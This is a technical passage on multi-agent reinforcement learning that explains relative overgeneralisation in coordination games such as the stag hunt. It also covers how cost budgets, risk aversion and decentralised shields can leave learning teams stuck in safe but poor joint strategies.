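This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. A learner prefers an action that does fairly well whatever its partner chooses over one that does best when its partner makes the right choice. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, credit the term to Wiegand. They picture the joint rewards as a landscape with a low, wide hill and a high, narrow one. On the wide hill, a slightly different choice by a partner changes the reward little, so more random pairings turn out well. They add that a search drawn to the wide hill gives up some reward for robustness, which may matter more on some problems.

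Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways to score an action u when the partner can answer with any action u′ from a set U′:

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{|U'|}\sum_{u'} R(u,u') \qquad\qquad \text{maximum: } \max_{u'} R(u,u').$$

For Agent 1 in the climbing game, the averages put C first. The maxima are 11, 7 and 5, which puts A first.

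Agents sometimes abandon the best joint action because their partners choose it slightly too rarely. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the reward is 3 if both agents choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. A has the higher average reward only if the partner chooses it with a probability above 2/5. A partner that picks at random among three actions chooses A with probability 1/3, so both agents move away from it.

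Relative overgeneralisation differs from non-stationarity, in which partners keep changing and make old estimates wrong. If Agent 2 in the climbing game played at random forever, Agent 1's estimate of −6.33 for A would be accurate, and C would be its best choice. The estimate is useless only because the team is looking for a pair of policies in which Agent 2 doesn't play at random.

Good joint strategies are even harder to find when several agents explore at once. Matignon and colleagues note that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten agents and ε = 0.05, at least one agent's random choice disturbs the result in about 40% of steps.

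Rarity of success is a separate problem. In the climbing game, two agents acting at random get the 11 once in nine rounds on average, so they see it often but still learn to avoid it. Suppose instead that a joint success came up once in a thousand rounds and every other result paid 0. The agents might wait a long time for the first success, but the failures before it wouldn't count against the action, and the success would raise the estimate for that action above all the others.

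### A hunt with and without punishment

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of success being rare, using a larger task. Eight agents, each seeing only the squares around it, hunted eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. The team earned a reward of 10 if two agents next to the same prey tried to catch it in the same step, and received a penalty p if only one tried.

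Böhmer and colleagues mainly compared their method with value decomposition networks (VDN), which rate a joint action by adding up one score per agent. Without a penalty, VDN did as well as their method. VDN became less reliable as the penalty grew, and at p = −1.5 it failed completely. At p = −2, two other methods, QMIX and independent Q-learning, also finished with a return of 0. Every version of the task required two hunters for a catch, so the need for a partner can't explain the difference in results.

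A rough calculation shows why p = −2 discourages attempts. Suppose a partner is standing next to the prey and picks each of its six actions equally often. An attempt then earns 10 with probability 1/6 and −2 with probability 5/6, for an average of 0. Early in training there is often no partner next to the prey, so the true average is negative.

The proposed method, a deep coordination graph, adds a score for every pair of agents. With all pairs included, it learned near-optimal hunting in every run at p = −2. The joint-action learners of 1998 also had values for pairs of actions, but each agent chose its own action alone after predicting its partner's. In a coordination graph, the agents exchange messages to choose a joint action, which requires a central controller or a communication link while they act.

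These results are from 2020. Not every team task has this problem. VDN and the coordination graph performed similarly on almost all maps in combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, and Böhmer and colleagues conclude that this widely used benchmark probably doesn't involve relative overgeneralisation.

### The odds in a stag hunt

In the stag hunt, it is possible to calculate how unlikely the good outcome is. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to bring down, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Each hunter has its own reward here, so the game is not fully cooperative, but both do best if both hunt the stag. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use these example rewards:

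| A hunter's own reward | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | a = 4 | c = −10 |
| **Hunts hare** | b = 3 | d = 1 |

Let θ be the probability that the partner hunts the stag. Hunting it too is the better choice if

$$a\theta + c(1-\theta) > b\theta + d(1-\theta), \quad\text{that is,}\quad (a-b)\,\theta > (d-c)(1-\theta).$$

Now write ε for (a − b)/(d − c). This compares what a hunter gains by joining a partner on the stag with what it loses by going after the stag alone. The condition becomes

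$$\theta > \frac{1}{1+\epsilon}.$$

In the example, ε is 1/11, so the threshold for the partner's probability of hunting the stag is 11/12. A policy gradient learner raises its own probability of hunting the stag when its partner's is above this threshold and lowers it when its partner's is below. If both learners start at random probabilities between 0 and 1, each has a 1/12 chance of starting above the threshold, and there is a 1/144 chance that both do.

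Tang and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on the chance of success. If a − b = ε(d − c) for some ε between 0 and 1, and both starting probabilities are uniformly random, then policy gradient learning finds the stag equilibrium with a probability of at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1+2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}.$$

In the example, the probability that at least one hunter starts above the threshold is 23/144, or about 16%. If neither does, both hunters' probabilities fall from the first update and never recover. At least one hunter therefore has to start above the threshold, though that may not be enough.

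Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, present a similar theorem but state that the probability equals ε²/(1 + 2ε + ε²), which is 1/144 in the example. This is the probability that both hunters start above the threshold. Such a start leads to the stag, but so do some others, so the expression is better read as a lower bound.

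The two formulas differ on starts where one hunter is above the threshold and the other is below. The higher probability falls while the lower one rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses the threshold first. If both hunters follow their exact gradients at the same rate, they end up hunting the stag whenever their starting probabilities average more than 11/12. The chance of this is 2ε²/(1 + ε)², which is 1/72 (about 1.4%) in the example.

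A heavier penalty for hunting the stag alone makes agents less likely to learn to cooperate. When c, the payoff for hunting it alone, is −100, a partner would have to hunt the stag more than 101 times out of 102 for joining in to be the better choice. Tang and colleagues ran a standard policy gradient method ten times at each of four values of c from −5 to −100. It rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as c fell.

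### Learning from the best results

Since averages mislead these agents, several methods give more weight to good results than to bad ones. The most radical is distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000. An agent raises its estimate for an action when a result is better than expected and never lowers it. In the climbing game, once the agent has received 11 for A, its estimate for A stays at 11 however many times it receives −30.

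Optimism alone doesn't tell two agents which of several good outcomes to aim for. Claus and Boutilier tried a form of optimism in the penalty game with k = −10, letting each agent rate an action by the best reward it could bring. Actions A and C looked equally good, so the agents kept failing to choose the same one. When each agent also took into account how likely its partner was to play the matching action, the pair reached a best joint action every time. Distributed Q-learning solves this problem with the convention that an agent keeps its current choice until it finds a strictly better one.

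Chance is a greater difficulty. In one variant of the climbing game, both agents playing B earns 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner remembers the 14 and prefers B to A. Matignon and colleagues measured how often four methods ended at the best joint action:

| | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, one random reward | Climbing game, all rewards random |
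|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Hysteretic Q-learning is a milder form of optimism with two learning rates:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,(r-Q(a)) & \text{if } r \ge Q(a)\\ \beta\,(r-Q(a)) & \text{if } r < Q(a)\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha.$$

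Rewards below the estimate still lower it, but slowly. Suppose β is a tenth of α and the partner in the climbing game plays at random. Agent 1's estimates then settle at about 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. A now ranks first, although its plain average was −6.33. The learner can still overestimate an action whose reward is random. If both agents keep choosing B in the variant where doing so gives 14 or 0, the estimate for B settles at about 12.7, which is higher than any reward A can give.

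Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) also tracks how often an action has earned its best reward, and gives that reward more weight the more often it occurs. It had the best results in the table, but it works only in one-round games.

Lenient learners start out optimistic and become stricter. Panait and colleagues argue that low rewards early in training mostly reflect a partner's random choices, while later ones are informative. They tested the idea with an evolutionary algorithm on a landscape with a wide hill 950 high and a narrow one 1,050 high. When the algorithm judged each action by a single pairing, it reached 960 on average over 250 runs. When it took the best of ten pairings, it reached 1,042. With ten pairings at first and two later on, it reached 1,047 with the same total number of evaluations.

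Deciding when to become strict is harder in longer tasks. Palmer and colleagues built a version of the climbing game in which two simulated firefighters must each make an irreversible choice on the way to a fire. Lenient and hysteretic learners did fairly well when they could see each other choose, but settled on worse joint policies when they could not. Learners that stayed lenient overvalued actions that had been rewarded by luck, while those that began to average their rewards suffered from relative overgeneralisation. Palmer and colleagues had more success by estimating the range of total rewards that coordinated episodes produce and discarding episodes outside it.

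Liu and Fang look at the whole spread of returns. While partners are unreliable, hunting the stag has a lower average return than hunting the hare, but its best returns are higher. Their agents add a bonus that emphasises these best returns and shrinks during training. The agents learned to coordinate in a ten-round stag hunt without access to each other's rewards.

MaxMax Q-learning (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies optimism to tasks with continuous movement. Each agent learns to predict the range of situations that might follow its action, depending on what its partners do. It draws 15 samples from this range and updates its estimate using the best one. In one test, two agents had to enter a target area together and were penalized whenever only one was inside. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the average return from −15.7 to −18.0 with MaxMax Q-learning, from −19.1 to −50.1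 with a hysteretic method and from −30.9 to −60.3 with plain independent learners. The larger penalty itself accounts for part of each drop, but the plain learners had also become stuck outside the target. The method's derivation assumes a deterministic environment, but the method also beat the alternatives in a simple game with random transitions and rewards.

### Changing the rewards during training

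Tang and colleagues change the game rather than the learning rule. Their method, reward randomisation, trains separate teams under many randomly drawn reward functions, tests all the resulting policies in the original game, then keeps the best one and trains it further there. Hunting the stag may be easy to learn in a game where the penalty for failure is small, and it is still an equilibrium under the original rewards.

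For the stag hunt, N random games provably produce the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ if the four rewards are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Ten games give at least a 99.4% chance, however severe the penalty in the original game. At the idealised success rate of 1/72, ordinary training would need about 365 restarts to match this.

Another test of reward randomisation used *Monster-Hunt*, a grid game in which two agents each gain 5 points for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and gain 2 for eating an apple. Reward randomisation followed by further training found the best strategy in all three runs. Six other methods, one of which rewarded the agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, ended with much lower rewards. The most useful training games often gave no reward for apples and replaced the penalty for meeting the monster alone with a bonus.

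Agents can meet a simulated monster alone as often as they like because it does no harm. When failures are real, optimism changes what a learner concludes from them, but not how many occur. Two agents that explore the climbing game at random receive −30 in two rounds out of nine on average, even if they later disregard it. If each −30 stands for a collision, every one counts toward the safety constraint, and the agents would have more than twice as many as a budget of 0.1 collisions per round allows. A multiplier would then subtract the collisions from the reward, which can create a penalty game in a task that had no penalties. A risk-averse learner would give the collisions even more weight.

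## How a safety constraint can leave a team waiting

A price on collisions can turn an easy coordination game into a penalty game, and a team that has learned to wait because of the price may go on waiting after the price has dropped to zero. The full argument rests on five premises:

- The best joint policy meets the constraint, so the designer never meant to rule it out.
- Until the agents have learned that policy, their attempts at it cost more than the budget allows.
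- The constraint therefore makes them attempt it less often.
- The team has a safe fallback that no agent can improve on alone.
- The agents explore independently of one another, so they rarely leave the fallback together.

All five can be true at once, as a small version of the corridor shows. But each depends on the task or the learning method, and changing one number in the example is sometimes enough to stop the team from waiting.

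### The corridor with a price on collisions

In this invented illustration, each robot keeps left, keeps right or waits. If both keep to their own left or both to their own right, they pass each other and the team receives 10. If both wait, it receives 2, perhaps because they can sort parcels at the entrance. Every other combination pays 0, and robots that choose opposite sides also collide, at a cost of 1. Subtracting λ times the cost from the reward gives:

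| | Robot B keeps left | Robot B waits | Robot B keeps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A keeps left** | 10 | 0 | −λ |
| **Robot A waits** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Robot A keeps right** | −λ | 0 | 10 |

This is Claus and Boutilier's penalty game with k = −λ and waiting as the safe action B. Passing on matching sides causes no collisions, so it meets any budget. In a real task, a designer can write a good policy by hand, or train one in a simulator without the constraint, and check whether it stays within the budget.

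Against a partner that picks uniformly at random, a robot that moves to either side earns (10 − λ)/3 on average, and a robot that waits earns 2/3. When λ is 0, moving earns five times as much as waiting, so untrained robots learn to move. Moving earns more than waiting only while λ is below 8.

Suppose the budget allows 0.02 collisions per run. Two robots that act at random collide in two runs out of nine, so with a step size of 1, λ rises by about 0.2 per update and passes 8 after 40 updates. It can pass 8 sooner if the robots learn to move before they settle on a side, because they no longer wait and so collide in half of all runs.

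The price has a useful effect as well. If the partner keeps right with probability r and left with probability l, keeping right is worth

$$(10r - \lambda l) - (10l - \lambda r) = (10+\lambda)(r-l)$$

more than keeping left. A higher price therefore gives a robot a stronger reason to follow whichever side its partner favours, and a slight lean can be enough. If the partner keeps right 40% of the time, keeps left 20% and waits 40%, then keeping right beats waiting until λ reaches 16. If the partner moves just as often but splits evenly between the sides, moving loses to waiting once λ passes about 7.3. So the price doesn't always drive the team to wait. It does so when it climbs faster than the robots settle on a side.

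### Why the team stays when the price falls

Once both robots wait, they no longer collide, and the collision penalty λ falls by 0.02 per update until it reaches zero. In the helicopter example, a lower penalty was enough to get the learner flying again, but the robots in the corridor stay where they are. A robot that moves while its partner waits has nobody to collide with, so it earns 0 instead of 2 whatever the penalty.

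Suppose the partner moves with probability m and picks its side at random. Moving then earns m(10 − λ)/2 and waiting earns 2(1 − m), so moving is better if

$$m > \frac{4}{14-\lambda}.$$

Even when λ = 0, so that the robots learn from the plain reward with no penalty for collisions, a robot would stop waiting only if its partner moved in more than 29% of runs. A partner that has learned to wait, and picks one of the three actions at random in 5% of runs, moves in only 3.3% of them, so both robots keep waiting.

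How firmly the team is stuck depends on the reward for waiting. If that reward is w instead of 2, the threshold at λ = 0 becomes w/(5 + w). If the reward is zero, any movement by the partner makes moving worthwhile, so the team starts trying again as soon as λ drops below 10. With 5% exploration, the team keeps waiting only if the reward for waiting is more than about 0.17. A team whose fallback achieves nothing should therefore be less likely to get stuck than a team with a mediocre but steady alternative.

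The example also assumes that the learners average their results. In distributed Q-learning, an agent never lowers an estimate, so one success would fix the value of that side at 10, whatever the penalty. The penalty would then no longer deter the robots, and they would keep colliding until they coordinated.

### A limit on collisions also limits successes

The penalty discussed so far changes which actions the robots' objective favours. A safety budget that applies during training also limits how much they can practise, even if that objective favours more practice.

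Let each robot move with probability p and pick a side at random. Both move in p² of the runs, and they match in half of these, so

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{collision}) = \frac{p^2}{2}.$$

A budget of 0.02 collisions per run therefore allows at most 0.02 successes per run, which the robots reach at p = 0.2. That is an average of 20 successes and 20 collisions in a thousand runs. A single robot trying to get round a parked trolley can learn which side is blocked from one bump. It learns much less from bumping into another robot that is still learning, because that robot might have gone the other way.

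Larger teams fare worse. Suppose three robots must all keep to the same side, and any two on opposite sides clash. With p = 0.2, all three match in p³/4 = 0.2% of runs. At least two of them clash in 5.4%:

$$\underbrace{3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12}_{\text{two move}} + \underbrace{p^3\cdot\tfrac34}_{\text{three move}} = 0.048 + 0.006 = 0.054.$$

That is 27 runs with a clash for every success. To get back to the budget of 0.02, the robots would have to lower p to about 0.12. They would then succeed about once in 2,400 runs, compared with once in 50 for two robots under the same budget.

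A Lagrangian method imposes a similar limit over time, though not in every run. Each update adds η times the excess over the budget to λ, so λ is always at least η times the total excess so far. If λ starts at zero and has to stay below 8, the total excess can't go beyond 8/η. With a step size of 1, the excess in collisions per run, added up over all updates, can reach at most 8. With a step size of 0.01, it can reach 800. A smaller step size therefore gives beginners a larger one-off allowance of collisions while they practice.

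The limit restricts practice only if practice causes harm. In a simulator with no budget during training, the robots can collide as often as they need to. A failed attempt that wastes time without hurting anyone also adds no cost and leaves λ at zero.

### Safe policies that no single agent can improve

The multiplier is only one way to enforce a constraint, and a team can get stuck under a hard limit too. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, describe the resting points of a team whose members share a constraint. Let J be the shared objective and F the set of joint policies that meet the constraint. A joint policy π* in F is a generalised Nash equilibrium if

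$$J(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \le J(\pi^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i \text{ with } (\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \in F,$$

where π*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. No agent can raise the shared objective by a change of its own that keeps the team within the constraint.

In the corridor, both robots waiting is such an equilibrium, and so is each way of passing on matching sides. Waiting would be an equilibrium even without the constraint, but a shared constraint can also create poor equilibria that didn't exist before. For example, two robots might share a power supply that delivers at most one kilowatt. With the full kilowatt, robot A moves two parcels an hour and robot B moves one. If B is using the whole supply, A can't draw any power without exceeding the limit, and if B alone draws less, the team's output falls. The team stays at one parcel an hour, although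 it could move two. Every other way of dividing the full kilowatt is also an equilibrium. Without the limit, both robots would run at full power.

Li and Azizan distinguish team-optimal joint policies, which no other joint policy can outperform, from person-by-person optimal ones, which are Nash equilibria. They aim for person-by-person optimality because team optimality typically requires stronger assumptions, such as convexity, or an algorithm that updates whole joint actions. Convexity would rule out inferior local optima where the team could stop.

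Their algorithm requires safety at every step and gives each agent two policies. Agents use their safety policies to try to keep the team as safe as possible, regardless of reward. They use their task policies to pursue the reward, but only through actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. The agents update one at a time in random order, each taking account of the earlier updates. This reduces the calculation: ten agents with three actions each have 30 actions to compare instead of 59,049 joint actions. Updating in turn also protects the team, because if agents changed their policies at the same time, one agent's change could make another's unsafe. Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium in problems with finitely many states and actions.

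In the corridor, that equilibrium can be one where both robots wait. The task policies start as copies of the safety policies, and suppose these make both robots wait. The first robot to update would get 2 for waiting and 0 for moving alone, so it waits. The second robot does the same, and the algorithm has converged. If the safety policies instead make robot A keep right while B waits, which is just as safe, and B updates first, B will choose to keep right and the team gets 10. A single robot that commits to one side can therefore get the team out of waiting, as long as it keeps moving, and getting 0, until its partner responds.

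The estimate of which states are safe can have the same problem. Suppose two robots are heading for each other and will scrape unless both swerve to their right. If both safety policies are to brake, neither robot can prevent the scrape by changing its own policy, so the algorithm counts the situation as unsafe, even though the pair could handle it. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the safe region the agents find isn't unique and depends on the initial policies and the order of updates. Outside that region, their agents pursue safety alone. A team could therefore turn back from a place it could cross safely, because its members have never coordinated there.

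Such a team may still do well. On existing benchmarks, Li and Azizan report much higher rewards and fewer violations than with earlier methods. The algorithm they tested approximates the one in the proof by using multipliers, because the exact sets of safe actions can't be computed when actions are continuous.

### What a shared signal changes

The robots collide because each picks a side independently. If both could see a lamp that turned green in 20% of runs, they could keep right when it was green and wait when it wasn't. They would then pass each other in those 20% of runs and never collide, so the budget would no longer limit how often they succeed.

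Each robot now chooses its action from π_i(a_i | h_i, s), where s is the signal. The robots' choices are still independent for any given signal, but they are correlated across runs. Without the signal, the product form of the joint policy would prevent this correlation.

The lamp has to signal where the robots should go as well as when. If it signals only when to move, two robots still collide as often as they succeed. A timing signal alone would help three robots, though, because they would collide three times for every success instead of 27.

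A central controller goes further by choosing the joint action itself. It can try the nine combinations, keep a separate estimate for each, and then pick one that gives a reward of 10. In this game, it needs at most two collisions to learn which combinations to avoid.

With more robots, trying every combination becomes impractical. Ten robots with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, and all but 2,047 of them put at least two robots on opposite sides. A controller that chose among these at random would cause a collision about 97% of the time. It needs to generalise, for example by learning once that any two robots on opposite sides collide. Agents that report hazards to each other can spread this knowledge without a controller.

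The reply works well for teams that train in a simulator, because the designer can provide the lamp during training and remove it later. Once both robots have learned a rule such as "always keep right", they no longer need a signal. The reply works less well if the right choice depends on something only one robot can see, or if the robots belong to different owners and learn while in use. Then it is fair to say that the robots explore independently, and the limit on successes applies.

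### Risk-averse learners in the stag hunt

Two groups of researchers have recently trained risk-averse agents in versions of the stag hunt. These agents accept a lower average reward to avoid bad outcomes, but they have no cost budget.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, placed two agents on a 9 × 9 grid with hares near the starting points and stags in the corners. Each agent picked up one kind of animal. When the agents met, each received a reward of 4 if both held stags, or 2 if both held hares. If one held a stag and the other a hare, the stag holder received 0 and the hare holder received 2. Training lasted 5,000 episodes of 75 steps each, and the agents could meet several times in an episode.

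A risk-neutral agent should hunt the stag in a single meeting if its partner does so more than half the time. Gonzales and colleagues define risk aversion through a formula that values an uncertain payoff u at

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau u}\big].$$

With this valuation, the agent should hunt the stag only if the probability that its partner will do the same is above 1/(1 + e^{−2τ}). This threshold is 50% when τ is close to 0, 73% when τ is 0.5 and 88% when τ is 1. So caution makes the good equilibrium harder to reach, even though two agents that are certain of each other would lose nothing by hunting stags.

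In the experiment, the most risk-averse teams settled on hares and earned about 20 per episode, while the least risk-averse teams learned to hunt stags and earned nearly 60. Risk-neutral agents also learned to hunt stags, with returns in between. In the formula, a larger τ means more risk aversion, but the discussion of the experiments treats a smaller τ as more risk-averse. The labels here follow the discussion, which fits the results better because agents with a high τ behaved like the risk-neutral ones. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

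Caution helped when the partner was unreliable. At each step, Gonzales and colleagues replaced the partner's action, with some probability, with a fixed one, such as always moving in the same direction. In the stag hunt, the most cautious agents kept most of their return at every level of disturbance, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these figures are relative to each team's return before the disturbance, so a team that starts at 60 and loses two thirds of its return still matches a team that starts at 20 and loses nothing.

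Evidence from a second game, Overcooked, is more favourable to caution. Two agents share a cramped kitchen and must put onions in a pot, fetch a plate and deliver the soup. Risk aversion reduced the teams' performance only slightly when agents played with their usual partners. When the partner's action was replaced 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their performance, while risk-neutral and less risk-averse ones kept less than 40%. An agent in this kitchen can do useful work without constantly relying on its partner, which may explain why caution reduced performance so little.

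Gonzales and colleagues also paired agents that had not trained together. The cautious agent often earned two to three times as much reward as a partner trained with a Nash-based method. Both agents receive the same reward for a delivered soup, so the gap presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as placing an onion. This suggests that the cautious agent did more of the work, but it doesn't show whether the pair served more soup.

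Agents can adjust their level of caution after training. Liu and Fang train agents to predict other agents' actions from their own observations, and let them keep improving these predictions after training, when they no longer receive rewards. The prediction task shares part of its network with the policy, so an agent that has learned to hunt stags can change its behaviour when it meets a partner that doesn't cooperate.

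Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, make the theoretical case against caution more bluntly. In their stag hunt, a joint hunt yields 5, a hare yields 2 and hunting the stag alone yields −5, so a risk-neutral agent should hunt the stag only if its partner does so at least 70% of the time. They then value an action at its average payoff minus β times the standard deviation. A hare always yields 2, so this penalty lowers only the value of hunting the stag. At β = 0.5, solving their condition directly raises the threshold to 87%. Their published approximation also raises it, but only to 72%, because it divides by the difference between the best and worst payoffs one time too many.

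Their experiments are much harder to use as evidence. The main runs test a remedy that leaves the value of the rewards alone and rescales what the agent learns from hunting the stag by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

where p̂ is the agent's running estimate of how often its partner cooperates. A positive β shrinks these updates, by at most a fifth at β = 1, and a negative β enlarges them. Over 3,000 episodes, agents with β = 1 learned to hunt the stag more than 92% of the time under heavy partner noise, and agents with β = −1 did so about 10% of the time. An ordinary policy gradient method without the rescaling settled at about 63% in the runs without added noise.

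Here Ganguly and colleagues call β = 1 risk-seeking and β = −1 risk-averse, which reverses the definition in the rest of their paper. In an additional test, they call β = 1 and β = 2 risk-averse. These agents fell to about 50% cooperation when the partner was very noisy, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%. So β = 1 is labelled risk-seeking in the test where it gave the best result and risk-averse in the test where it did poorly. Only the additional test could support the claim about risk aversion, because the main runs vary the size of the updates, whatever the labels.

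The partner in the main runs wasn't learning either. Its strategy was redrawn at each step from a distribution that favours neither action, so it should have hunted the stag about half the time. If these runs used the payoffs above, hunting the stag would have earned 0 on average and hunting the hare 2, so the agents that chose the hare would have chosen the best reply to an unreliable partner.

### Risk aversion and cost budgets

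Risk aversion and a cost budget can both make a team avoid a joint strategy while its members are still unpredictable. Risk aversion discourages uncertainty in reward, while a cost budget limits harm. An action that always gives a reward of 3 and always scratches the wall has no uncertainty, so risk aversion gives an agent no reason to avoid it, though a cost budget may rule it out. A risk-averse agent may refuse an action that gives a reward of 10 or 0 by chance, even if it harms nobody and so uses none of the budget. In a stag hunt, failing to catch the stag means a low reward but doesn't necessarily violate a safety constraint.

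The multiplier λ falls once the team stops causing harm, whereas a fixed degree of risk aversion stays the same throughout training. Risk-averse teams that hunt hares are still following their objective. The robots in the corridor keep waiting even when λ is zero and their objective favours passing, because neither can do so alone.

The stag hunt on the grid therefore supports part of the argument: learners that give more weight to bad outcomes can settle on a safe but poor joint strategy. It doesn't show that a cost budget has this effect, because neither group varied one. Aydeniz and colleagues did see agents stand still in experiments on their own remedy, E2C, but this can have other causes, such as a budget too tight for any version of the task.

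A direct test would vary only the budget, using values that the best joint policy is known to meet, and keep the task, learning algorithm and amount of training the same. It would measure the share of training runs in which the team finds that policy. Repeating the test with a shared signal would show how much of any loss comes from independent exploration. Repeating it with one learner and a partner that always keeps right would show how much a single agent loses under the same budgets.

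## Dividing one safety rule among several agents

The two robots in the corridor could use a shield instead of a penalty for collisions. A shield for a single robot only has to identify which of that robot's actions are safe, but in the corridor, whether keeping left is safe depends on what the other robot does at the same time. If the robots choose separately, someone has to split the pair's rule into one rule for each robot, and the split determines which joint actions the team can ever try.

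### Why separate permissions lose good joint actions

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. We can think of 1 as entering a passage with room for one robot:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | safe | safe |
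| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | safe, highest reward | unsafe |

A cautious designer gives each agent a mask, which is a list of the actions it may choose. The list includes only actions that are safe whatever the teammate does. Neither agent may then choose 1, because the other might choose 1 as well. Only (0,0) is left, so the agents never try (1,0), however long they train.

These masks are stricter than they need to be. If agent 2's mask contains only 0, agent 1 can safely have both actions, and the team can try (1,0). But no pair of masks allows all three safe joint actions. Separate masks always permit a Cartesian product, meaning every combination of one action from each mask:

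$$R = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n.$$

If a product of the agents' individual action sets contains (1,0) and (0,1), it also contains (1,1), which is unsafe. The designer therefore has to exclude at least one safe joint action, and giving priority to the wrong agent excludes the best one.

Masks can rule out more safe joint actions when the team is larger. Suppose ten robots share the passage and at most one may enter at a time. Eleven joint actions are safe, but masks can allow only two of them, because two robots that are both free to enter might enter together. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) mentions a rule under which an even number of agents must pick a certain action. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 joint actions satisfy this rule. But any agent with a free choice could make the number odd,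 so the masks have to fix every agent's action in advance, and the team can't explore at all.

In the corridor, where each robot keeps left, keeps right or waits, seven of the nine joint actions are safe. If each robot's mask must be safe against every choice by its partner, both robots can only wait from the start. If the designer instead lets both robots keep right or wait, the masks allow four joint actions, all safe, and the one where both keep right earns 10. Against a partner that picks at random between its two permitted actions, keeping right is worth 5 on average and waiting 1, so the robots should quickly learn to pass each other without ever colliding.

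### One shield for the whole team

A team doesn't need a separate mask for each agent if one shield checks the team's joint action. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a central shield of this kind. Every agent proposes an action, and the shield lets the joint action through if it is safe. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible, and each agent whose choice it changed receives a penalty.

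In their example, two agents move along a row of cells. Each earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or 6 and loses 1 in a collision. If one agent stays put and its neighbour tries to move into the same cell, the shield makes the neighbour stay too and subtracts 1 from its reward. To compute this shield, the designer needs only a coarse model of how each joint action changes the distance between the agents.

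A central shield can permit every safe joint action, including (1,0) in the first example. However, the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. It also requires communication, because it has to receive every agent's proposed action before any agent moves. Melcer and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many environments.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce the computation with factored shields. Each shield covers one part of the joint state space and monitors only the agents in that part, so agents join or leave a shield as they move. Both kinds of shield kept the agents safe in six test problems without making the learned policies worse, and the factored version handled more agents. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* describes a related design in which shields split and merge as the situation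 changes.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object that factored shields save much computation only if very few agents ever interact. They also point out that dynamic shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can't guarantee safety indefinitely.

### Local shields and the right of way

Melcer and colleagues split a central shield into one local shield per agent, so that the agents don't need to communicate at runtime. For each situation, their algorithm picks an arbitrary safe joint action. It then goes through the agents in turn and tries to add more actions to each agent's mask, the set of actions that agent is allowed to take. It adds an action only if every new combination with the actions in the other masks is safe.

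In the corridor, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the algorithm starts with both robots waiting and deals with robot A first. Keeping left and keeping right are both safe for A while B may only wait, so A gets all three actions. The algorithm then rejects both of B's moves because either could collide with one of A's, so B must always wait and the robots can never pass each other. If the algorithm starts with both robots keeping right, it ends with the good masks, in which each robot keeps right or waits. With A first, four of the seven safe starting points lead to masks that allow passing, and three lead to masks that force B to wait.

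Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. In a longer task this may do little harm, since the other robot can often wait a moment and then go. They note that agents usually need priority only when they are in each other's way. In their experiments, the local shields kept most of the actions that the central shields allowed. Agents with local shields always stayed safe, and in several tasks they did about as well as those with central shields.

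A local shield may need to remember what has happened, so the second condition is that each agent must be able to update this memory from its own observations. Suppose several agents each control a water valve and see only the flow, and water doesn't always flow through an open valve. An agent that sees no flow can't tell whether a partner's valve is closed. If the next set of safe actions depends on whether it is closed, the algorithm has to leave out some actions to avoid the ambiguity.

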